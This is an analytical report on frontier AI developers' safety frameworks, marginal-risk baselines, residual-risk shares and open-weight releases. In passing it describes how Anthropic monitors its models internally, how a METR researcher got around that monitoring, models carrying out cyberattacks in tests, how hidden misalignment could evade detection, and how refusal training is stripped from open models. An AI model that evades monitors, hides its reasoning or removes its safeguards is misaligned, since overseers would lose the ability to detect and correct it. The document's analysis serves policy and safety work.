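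OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are. GovAI reviewed this version. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. According to TechSpot, OpenAI was planning a revision by August.

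Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Whenever its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. In these cases, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that the comparison influenced the result, or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

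Anthropic's clause grew broader before the company replaced it. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk attributable to itself would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

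The February 2026 rewrite dropped this clause along with the fixed requirements it could have relaxed. Under the current policy, Anthropic may use a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its systems impose relatively less risk in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When this argument obliges Anthropic to publish a comparison with its competitors, it must also explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment, what benefits, if any, going ahead would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the oversight trust must approve a risk report only if the argument plays a major role. Otherwise, the chief executive and a designated safety officer can approve it by themselves.

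This definition depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic can't control what its competitors do, so it can reasonably treat their risks as given when making a single decision. But a competitor using the same definition would treat Anthropic's risks as unavoidable too.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) retains the clauses that Williams and colleagues quoted from the previous version. One lets Google lower its recommended security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. In another passage, on releasing models that could be misused, Google writes that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google's examples of what to consider before releasing a model that can automate AI research don't include competitors' models, so it seems to rely on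 comparisons with other developers' models mainly for misuse and security.

Meta has changed its test the most. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Neither of two equally capable models could meet that test, because each could substitute for the other. Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, Meta mostly tests whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a catastrophic scenario, which could be true of both models. But Meta also weakened the consequences in that revision, changing the measure for a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

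### Four baselines

A company that wants to know how much its new model helps someone carry out a cyberattack could compare the model with what people can do without AI, the models available on a fixed past date, its own previous model, or a competitor's current one.

Comparing a model with no AI includes everything that AI has added, but the comparison gets harder each year because fewer people work without AI and the world changes in other ways. A baseline set at a fixed date has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Comparing a model with the company's previous one is easy, since the company has both, but it leaves out any danger the previous model already posed. The competitor's model is the most useful baseline for judging whether a release would give attackers a new option today.

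Companies tend to use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a current one to decide what to do about it.

| Company | Baseline for calling a model dangerous | Effect of competitors' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons | Can help to justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and sometimes extra approval |
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021, for helping novices make known biological or chemical threats | Can lower the safeguards it requires |
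| Google | No generative AI, for misuse | Can lower its estimate of the risk from a release, or the security it applies |
| Meta | No general-purpose AI | No explicit clause for lowering safeguards |

This arrangement is defensible. A model that far exceeds the tools of 2021 deserves attention even if five other models also exceed them, and the best response may well depend on those five. But the 2021 baseline has little effect if a comparison with current models can cancel the consequences of exceeding it.

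Companies don't always make clear which baseline they are using. Meta counts an outcome as new if nobody could achieve it without general-purpose AI. But it defines uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, as comparisons with a control group that may use existing AI models. If those existing models are already dangerous, such a study could find no uplift from a model that clearly enables an outcome Meta counts as new.

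Alaga and Chen found this kind of inconsistency across the industry. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, they separate a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They warn that moving toward post-AI baselines can make each new model look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

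### Ten small increases

Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each release raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The risk starts at zero and reaches 10% after ten releases. The table shows how many points four of the releases appear to add under each baseline.

| Release | Compared with no AI | Compared with the models available after release 3 | Compared with the company's own previous model | Compared with the best model available |
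|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

If a regulator forbids any release that adds more than two points of risk beyond the best model available, all ten releases pass. If it instead forbids any release that brings the risk to more than five points above the level without AI, the sixth release fails.

The figures in the last column are accurate and add up to the full 10 points over all ten releases. (Comparisons with each company's previous model add up to 19 because they count most of the increases twice.) The mistake is to give each release a new two-point allowance without keeping a running total.

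The companies know about this problem. All six in GovAI's review belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that several models, each adding too little risk to cross a threshold, may together increase the risk a great deal, and calls this "risk creep".

An allowance per release also encourages companies to split releases into smaller steps. A company whose new model would add three points can release it in two stages of 1.5 points each, and both will pass. The regulator could instead limit how much each company adds per year. But if six companies may each add one point, the total risk can rise by six points a year while every company stays within its limit. Only a limit on the total would prevent this, and no single company can enforce one.

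A single release can also raise the baseline sharply. Suppose a reckless developer releases a model that adds six points of risk. Every other developer can then release an equally dangerous model and truthfully report adding no risk. If the reckless developer later withdraws its model, the risk may stay at six points, because by then attackers can use the others instead.

The forum argues that the baseline should be allowed to move because a fixed one could handicap a developer whose competitors are less strict. It doubts that developers could keep to a fixed standard without common rules for the whole industry. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard set in 2023 gradually goes out of date. These reasons justify updating a baseline occasionally, but not resetting it whenever a competitor releases something.

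Fixed thresholds can affect what a company does. OpenAI treats a model as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, whatever other models can do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company decided its unreleased Astra model posed a Critical risk. Its framework committed it to pausing development at that point, and it did so for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns. But OpenAI's marginal risk clause also covers Critical capabilities. If a competitor had already released such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could have considered relaxing its own requirements.

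### Checking that a release adds nothing

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker must show that the competitor's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A model's capabilities can be hard to judge, even for its developer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic knows much less about other companies' models. Published test results may exaggerate what a model can do, or come from methods that are hard to compare.

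A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and a user can't see them all by talking to the model. Williams and colleagues add that companies don't seem to have rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. Somebody also has to decide how large an increase in total risk counts as meaningful, and none of the frameworks gives a number.

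If a company is 80% sure of each of the three facts, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. Its errors will probably also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its competitor's model and underrate its competitor's safeguards. Both mistakes favour lowering its own safeguards.

Companies could reduce some of this uncertainty by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Models that anyone can download are also easier to examine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to accept comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

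Suppose the company is right about the competitor. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, three further conditions have to hold.

| Condition | What it means | GovAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the competitor's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | Attackers can easily start using it | Questionable |
| No complementarity | Having two risky models is no more useful to attackers than having one | Unlikely |

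Awareness matters because attackers may use a famous model if they have never heard of a more dangerous one. Suppose 100 people want to use AI to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success with a poorly guarded model and no chance with a well-guarded one. An obscure company's model is poorly guarded, but only 20 of the 100 know about it, so the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 18%. If the maker of an equally capable model that all 100 know about lowers its safeguards to the same level, the chance rises to about 63%. That company may have expected no increase, since a model with the same abilities and weak safeguards was already available.

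The same calculation applies if all 100 people know about the obscure model but 80 of them can't get it to work. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases. The main exception is switching from a website chatbot to a downloadable model, which the attacker has to install and run.

They consider the condition on complementarity the least likely to hold, because two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone, as in the cyberattack that needs two companies' products. A company's model could pass every test of what it adds when used by itself and still supply the part of an attack that another company's model can't.

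The argument that a model adds nothing is even weaker for harm that involves no attacker. If a model gives dangerous health advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, and a second model that gives such advice reaches more people. Loss of control is similar. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The second model would add nothing if both would fail in exactly the same circumstances, but Williams and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that escaped systems might share code and strategies and become harder to stop.

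### Is this only an excuse?

Some critics reject the reasoning even where the arithmetic is right, on the grounds that other dangerous industries don't work this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. European transport regulators do use a relative standard, known by its French initials as GAMAB, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. A clause that allows a company to follow its least careful competitor can instead lower the standard.

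Research on viruses is a partial exception. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk, whereas creating a new virus adds a new danger. But such laboratories operate under strict outside supervision, and even there the risks can accumulate quickly. If one careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the risk over a year is about 11%. A second laboratory just as careless raises it to about 21%, so the first laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the second's.

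The moral objection is that "everyone else is doing it" sometimes excuses harmless rule-breaking but doesn't normally excuse endangering other people's lives. Courts have faced a version of this argument. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions the courts would still hold all five owners liable, because otherwise none of them would be. Williams and colleagues also suggest that a company which adopts a safeguard and later weakens it would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

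The argument also may not excuse much, because there are so few frontier developers. If the total risk is 20% and is divided equally among five to eight companies, each accounts for 2.5 to 4 percentage points, which is still an enormous risk to impose on everybody else.

Dividing the total risk by the number of companies can greatly overstate what each one adds. In the race to superintelligence, for example, each of three developers adds only about 3% of the total. But the figure is this low only because the risk would be almost as high with two developers as with three. A marginal contribution that is tiny for this reason is evidence that the situation is desperate, so it would be odd to find it reassuring.

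Another reply is that people who work for safety-minded developers usually defend their work by saying that it lowers total risk, not just that it adds little, because their company does safety research and influences other developers. This is a more ambitious claim, and if it's true, the company's marginal contribution is negative. But it requires evidence that the company reduces risk, and showing that competitors' models are equally dangerous doesn't provide any.

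The companies have tried hardest to answer the objection that this reasoning undermines cooperation. If no company should build a system with an unacceptable risk, the obvious remedy is for all of them to agree not to build one. A policy of matching the least careful developer makes such an agreement less likely, because one defector releases all the others from their promises.

OpenAI's answer is to promise that it will stay more protective than the other developer. This prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective, but it could still weaken its safeguards a lot. If a competitor's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 99%, OpenAI could let its own drop to 55% and still keep the promise. The share of attempts that get through would rise from 1% to 45%. OpenAI's separate promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk would have to prevent this, and that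 promise depends on the judgements that Williams and colleagues consider very unreliable.

Anthropic and Google argue that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if others don't adopt them. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic later rewrote the policy, which some people saw as a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by someone involved in it, replies that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic did give that warning, but a commitment that depends on competitors protects the public much less than one that doesn't.

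Comparisons with competitors can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay. These promises make the policy more cooperative than its critics acknowledge. But Anthropic needs strong evidence of a competitor's good practices before it is bound to respond to them, while a marginal risk analysis only requires it to report what it knows about competitors and how that affected its decision. Requiring strong evidence in both cases would be safer.

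### One decision and the whole total

A marginal comparison is the right way to decide whether a particular release would change anything. If every plausible attacker already has an equally useful model, blocking the release would achieve very little. A developer should use the best model already available as its baseline, because a comparison with 2021 would include dangers it can no longer prevent by withholding its model. It also has to check whether the release would bring in extra users and whether the model could do more harm in combination with others.

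Alaga and Chen don't ask developers to give up such comparisons. They want each developer to specify which baseline it uses, be more open about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company could make its baselines clear by publishing two figures for each model. In the example of the ten releases, the last company would report that its model adds one point of risk to what was available yesterday, and that the risk is now ten points higher than it was before AI.

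The ten-point figure overstates that company's share because it includes the work of both companies, and the one-point figure understates it because it leaves out the company's four earlier releases. Adding up the increases from each company's releases gives five points each, which seems fair here because the companies took equal turns and each release added something new.

The result would seem much less fair if the two companies had finished identical models in the same week, each able to create the whole 10-point risk by itself. The company that released its model on Monday would be responsible for ten points and the one that waited until Tuesday for none, even though both had taken the same precautions. Each would therefore have had a good reason to let the other release first.

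## Adjusting the share for safety practices

Two companies can release identical models and still pose very different risks if one blocks nearly every request for help with a biological weapon and the other blocks few. Any measure based only on what the models can do gives both companies the same share. To give the careful company credit, we have to compare residual risk, the risk left after counting safeguards.

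### The fraction that gets through

Let h be the hazard, meaning the risk a developer's models would pose with no safeguards, and let s be the fraction of it that the safeguards stop. Then

residual risk = h × (1 − s)

Suppose developers A and B have equal hazards. A's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at serious misuse and B's stop 90%, so ten attempts get past B's for every one that gets past A's. If the risks are small enough to add, A's share is 1/11, or 9%, and B's is 91%.

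If A's safeguards actually stop 97%, the shares become 23% and 77%. An error of two percentage points makes A's share two and a half times as large. The same error in B's figure would hardly matter. If B's safeguards stopped only 88%, A's share would be 8%. We therefore need the most precise measurements for the developers with the best safeguards, but those safeguards fail so rarely that their failure rates are hard to measure.

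A filter can easily lose two percentage points of effectiveness. If it stops 99% of the attempts it checks but doesn't run on 2% of attempts, it stops about 97% overall. Theft can matter more, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without filters. If each developer has a 5% chance of theft, and theft exposes the full hazard, A's residual risk rises from 1% of its hazard to about 6%, and B's rises from 10% to 14.5%. A's share is then 29%, although its filters work as well as before.

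The formula also has to be applied to each threat separately. A filter on biology questions does not stop a model from tampering with its developer's software, so a company with excellent filters and poor internal monitoring has a high s for biological misuse and a low s for tampering.

### Grades for promises and practices

Outsiders seldom know s, but they can read what companies have promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them.

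Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%. Some of the gaps look fairly cheap to close. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, a routine practice in other dangerous industries.

Anthropic's score of 34% reflects which commitments its framework contains, not how much risk its safeguards prevent. Stelling and colleagues did not assess how good the commitments are, and they warn that companies may not do what they have written down. Anthropic has since replaced the framework they scored.

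The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had an independent panel grade nine companies in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first in the July edition with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

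Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also found that Meta and the three highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. A company's rank can't show whether its safety practices have weakened.

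### Turning a grade into a probability

Suppose we divide the risk between Anthropic and Google DeepMind using only these grades, and assume for illustration that their hazards are equal. If residual risk is proportional to the distance from a perfect 4.0, Anthropic's share of their combined risk is 40%. If each extra grade point cuts failures by a factor of ten, its share is 18%. We can't determine from the grades which conversion is right. The panel also graded governance and transparency, and a company could do well on both while its filters let more through than its competitor's.

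Choosing a conversion would require a record of outcomes. Lenders can use thousands of past defaults to check how often borrowers with each credit rating failed to pay. There has been no AI catastrophe, so an assessor would have to use something more common, such as how often testers get past the safeguards of companies with each grade. The assessor would then need a separate estimate of how often a breach leads to disaster. The index covers only nine companies, so even perfect records would leave a lot of uncertainty.

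A company could instead provide the missing steps itself. Stelling and colleagues recommend that each company state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then choose measurable signs of danger, set a measurable level of protection for each, and use a model of how harm occurs to explain why that protection keeps the residual risk below the maximum. An outsider could check this reasoning and get a probability from it. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. The best practices of all twelve combined would score only 28% on risk analysis as a whole.

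### Testing the safeguards themselves

Direct tests come closer to measuring s, though few independent results from 2026 are public. AISI looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that a model's filters miss it. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's account that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods. This is good evidence that outside testing finds gaps that a developer misses, but it doesn't give a value for s, because we can't infer the fraction of attackers who would find a gap from the number of gaps that experts found.

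Anthropic has measured something closer to a failure rate for its internal monitoring. AI models scan records of what other AI models do inside the company, and a second stage discards likely false alarms. Staff then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found several new ways around the monitoring, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

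Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's protections and never defeated Claude's, the widest published difference between two companies' safeguards. If that held for real attackers, Anthropic's share of the risk from misuse would be close to zero compared with Z.ai's. But Anthropic published the comparison, and the test was simulated and covered only the techniques that the testers tried.

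### Anthropic's report on itself

Anthropic has published the fullest self-assessment of any developer. Its August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It considers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and also discusses how the company speeds up AI development elsewhere. It doesn't treat hacking as a separate main threat, which thezvi finds odd.

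For each threat, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers both marginal risk and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second figure would help calculate shares if other companies published it too, because it doesn't depend on how careless a company's rivals are.

| Threat | Rating in February | Rating in August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
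| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known weapons, low for novel ones | Low but not negligible |

To assess misalignment, Anthropic adds up the expected catastrophic harm from three sources: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each source, it considers the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. This is the residual-risk formula with the hazard split into probability and expected harm.

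Anthropic argues that the harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, and that it would probably catch the other kinds before they caused a catastrophe. It doesn't put numbers on these factors, and thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

The factors also depend on one another. Much of the argument assumes that current models can't secretly plan and carry out harmful actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if they could. Suppose a hidden problem has a 1% chance of existing and a 10% chance of escaping detection. If models turned out to be good at hiding, both figures might rise, say to 10% and 80%, and an undetected problem would be 80 times as likely. Anthropic has already weakened one means of detection by accident. In about 5% of Mythos Preview's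 training episodes, the model's written reasoning was visible to the process that rewarded it, and Anthropic believes this substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model by reading that reasoning.

In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for its earlier models. In August, after its models carried out cyberattacks during tests, it raised its overall misalignment rating to "low". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), three of these attacks happened because an outside supplier had misconfigured a test environment, which let models running without their usual hacking safeguards reach the internet. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain of them.

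According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates that each well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make a novel biological weapon, that each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per group. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall estimates he quotes. He considers several of the inputs too low, since Anthropic itself thinks some attempts are probably under way.

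These estimates cover the whole threat, not just Anthropic's part in it, but they show how much precision to expect. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. If one developer's residual risk were that uncertain and its only rival's were known to be 1 in 1,000, the first developer's share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed a serious failure involving the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody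 reviewed the traffic at the time.

Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The value of s depends more on who was using the platforms than on how many messages they sent. If no attacker knew about the gap, the filters still covered nearly all the dangerous attempts. But Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that person would have faced no filter. The company now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it reported then. It also believes there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues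 unknown to us". This may be the more important admission, because Anthropic has fixed this gap but any it hasn't found would still be open.

Anthropic is an interested party. It wrote the report, chose the labels and concluded that its continued work on AI passes a cost-benefit test. Its account of its failures deserves more trust than its reassurances, since it has little reason to invent failures. It also had an instance of Mythos 5 compare the misalignment section with internal records. The published review described the section as candid overall but partly "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticized the company for redacting an informative incident. A model made by the same company isn't an independent reviewer, though this one did find fault.

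Other developers have disclosed individual incidents, but according to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. We can't calculate a share of residual risk from one company's labels without comparable information from the others.

### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviews of such reports began with a pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report generally presented the evidence clearly.

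METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in that month's broader Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its broader argument, Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

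METR wrote two versions of this review and recommends reading the first, which covers the report as METR received it. The second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, and still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A rating can therefore be right even when the company's argument for it is poor, but an outsider with only that argument would have had no good reason to believe the rating.

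The August report had no such outside review when it appeared. Anthropic's oversight trust had been able to request one since April, but had not done so (Anthropic 2026, policy history). Williams and Freund explain that the policy requires a third-party review only if a model meets the "highly capable" standard and the company has significantly redacted the report.

### Promises that change quietly

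A framework score can go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covers, who must carry it out or how strongly it binds the company. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

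Companies left 64% of the changes to their commitments unannounced, under a standard that requires their account to say how the commitment changed. Under a more lenient standard, which only requires the account to mention the commitment, the figure is 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the stricter standard, companies left 70% of the weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

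A Claude model did much of the initial classification, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The result also varies between 30% and 64% depending on what counts as telling the reader.

Anthropic discloses policy changes better than most developers, because since May 2025 it has published marked-up copies showing every change to its main policy. Readers need these copies to see changes that Anthropic's online summary doesn't make clear. In May 2026, the summary said Anthropic had revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but not that it had raised the threshold. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may now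 provide significant help but don't reach the new threshold.

Anthropic is less open about a separate framework it maintains to comply with the law. Zhu found a list of changes across four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company could check the list. California requires large developers to publish a changed framework within thirty days and justify the change. Zhu argues that they should also have to list every changed commitment, since they can leave some out of the justification.

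An assessor who estimates s from a company's written commitments should expect the estimate to drift above the true value, because most changes to those commitments weaken them and many of these weakenings are easy to miss. A weaker commitment doesn't prove that the company's safeguards got worse, however. The company may have dropped a measure that never worked, or it may still use a measure that it no longer wants to guarantee.

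### The cost of being candid

If we raise a company's share whenever it admits a failure, we reward companies that don't look for failures or don't report them. We know about the contractor platforms because Anthropic told us. Such openness has already drawn some criticism. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar of the US House of Representatives called the company's disclosures about its hacking incidents "troubling on its own terms" and noted that the first incident went undetected for about three months. The office also criticised Anthropic for withholding other information, so it wasn't only reacting to what the company had disclosed.

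Safety indexes give companies marks for transparency. This encourages disclosure, but it can also lower the estimated risk of a company that has only described its problems well. It would be better to treat a disclosure as evidence about s and to stop treating silence as evidence of success. Suppose A admits that its safeguards stop 97% of attempts, and B, with an equal hazard, claims 99% but publishes no supporting evidence. If we believe B, A's share is 75%. If we assume that B's safeguards stop only 90% until B shows otherwise, A's share is 23%, and B has a strong reason to publish its evidence.

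The assumed figure should depend on the purpose. For estimating the shares, it should be our best guess about companies that stay silent, which may not be as bad as 90%. For a levy, a regulator could reasonably set it lower, because a company that thinks the figure unfair can provide better evidence. Some details of a failed filter would help attackers, so the company should be able to share those confidentially with an assessor.

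## Tracing risk through released weights, distillation and published methods

A developer's safeguards protect only the copies of a model that the developer runs. Other people may download the weights, train their own model on the original's answers, or build one using the developer's published methods. They can then run a model with some of the same abilities and choose their own safeguards, or use none. Part of the risk from these models may count toward the original developer's share.

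| Route | Does the source agree? | Can anyone undo it? | Can outsiders trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Yes | No, because people keep copies | Usually, because most altered models name the original |
| Distillation | Often not | The source can ban accounts but can't take back its answers | Partly, because the source sees the requests but not the training |
| Published methods | Yes | No | Rarely, because reading a paper leaves no record |

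### Why nobody can recall a release

Companies run some safeguards outside the model, such as filters that check each request and systems that ban abusive users. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave these out. They can also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because that training only adjusted parameters that they can adjust again. They can train the model on examples in which it complies, or use a technique called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the parameters to suppress it.

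10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose safety training had been deliberately removed. Until late 2025, abliteration, one way of removing it, required some knowledge of how language models work inside. Then a tool called Heretic reduced it to a single command, and the number of new models without safety training rose from about 89 a month to 338.

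People had repackaged the stripped models 8,164 times, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. One account that published 936 of these copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but it had published only 11% of the total, and people also share copies through a separate service, Ollama. Of 1,643 programs that used stripped models, 10a Labs classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

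About 41% of the models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, at most a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The number of models is therefore better evidence of how easily people remove refusals than of how likely a catastrophe is.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may work better than patching a model afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining far better than patched models. But a user can still give the model the missing documents, and a capable model may be able to use them.

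Releasing weights can also weaken other companies' safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed models, where the developer's monitoring makes flaws harder to discover.

### Dividing the harm between releaser and adapter

Suppose an attack requires an adapter, meaning someone who removes an open model's refusals and trains it for the task. Either of two similar open models would work. The risk is 6 percentage points if the adapter and at least one of the models exist, and zero otherwise. The table shows how many points each party gets under four rules, first with two open models and then with only one.

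| Rule | Adapter, two models | Each releaser, two models | Adapter, one model | Releaser, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the releaser | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| All to the last actor | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the gain over the next-best model | – | 0 | – | 6 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The top row assumes that the adapter is equally likely to choose either model. Assigning all the risk to releasers gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it holds them responsible for a stranger's deliberate choices. Assigning it to the last actor fits the usual view that a criminal is responsible for a crime. But an anonymous hobbyist can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and this rule gives a company no reason to hold back a dangerous model.

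The third rule became influential in the debate about open models in 2024, when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed judging an open release by what it adds to existing tools. The rule applies only to models, so it gives the adapter no figure. It assigns each of the two releasers zero, because the other's model would still be available.

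The Shapley value averages each party's contribution over the six orders in which the three parties could arrive. The adapter completes the dangerous combination in the four orders where at least one model is already there. Each releaser completes it in one, when the adapter comes first and that releaser second. The adapter therefore gets 2/3 and each releaser 1/6, even though each releaser's last-in contribution is zero. With only one open model, there are two orders and each party gets half.

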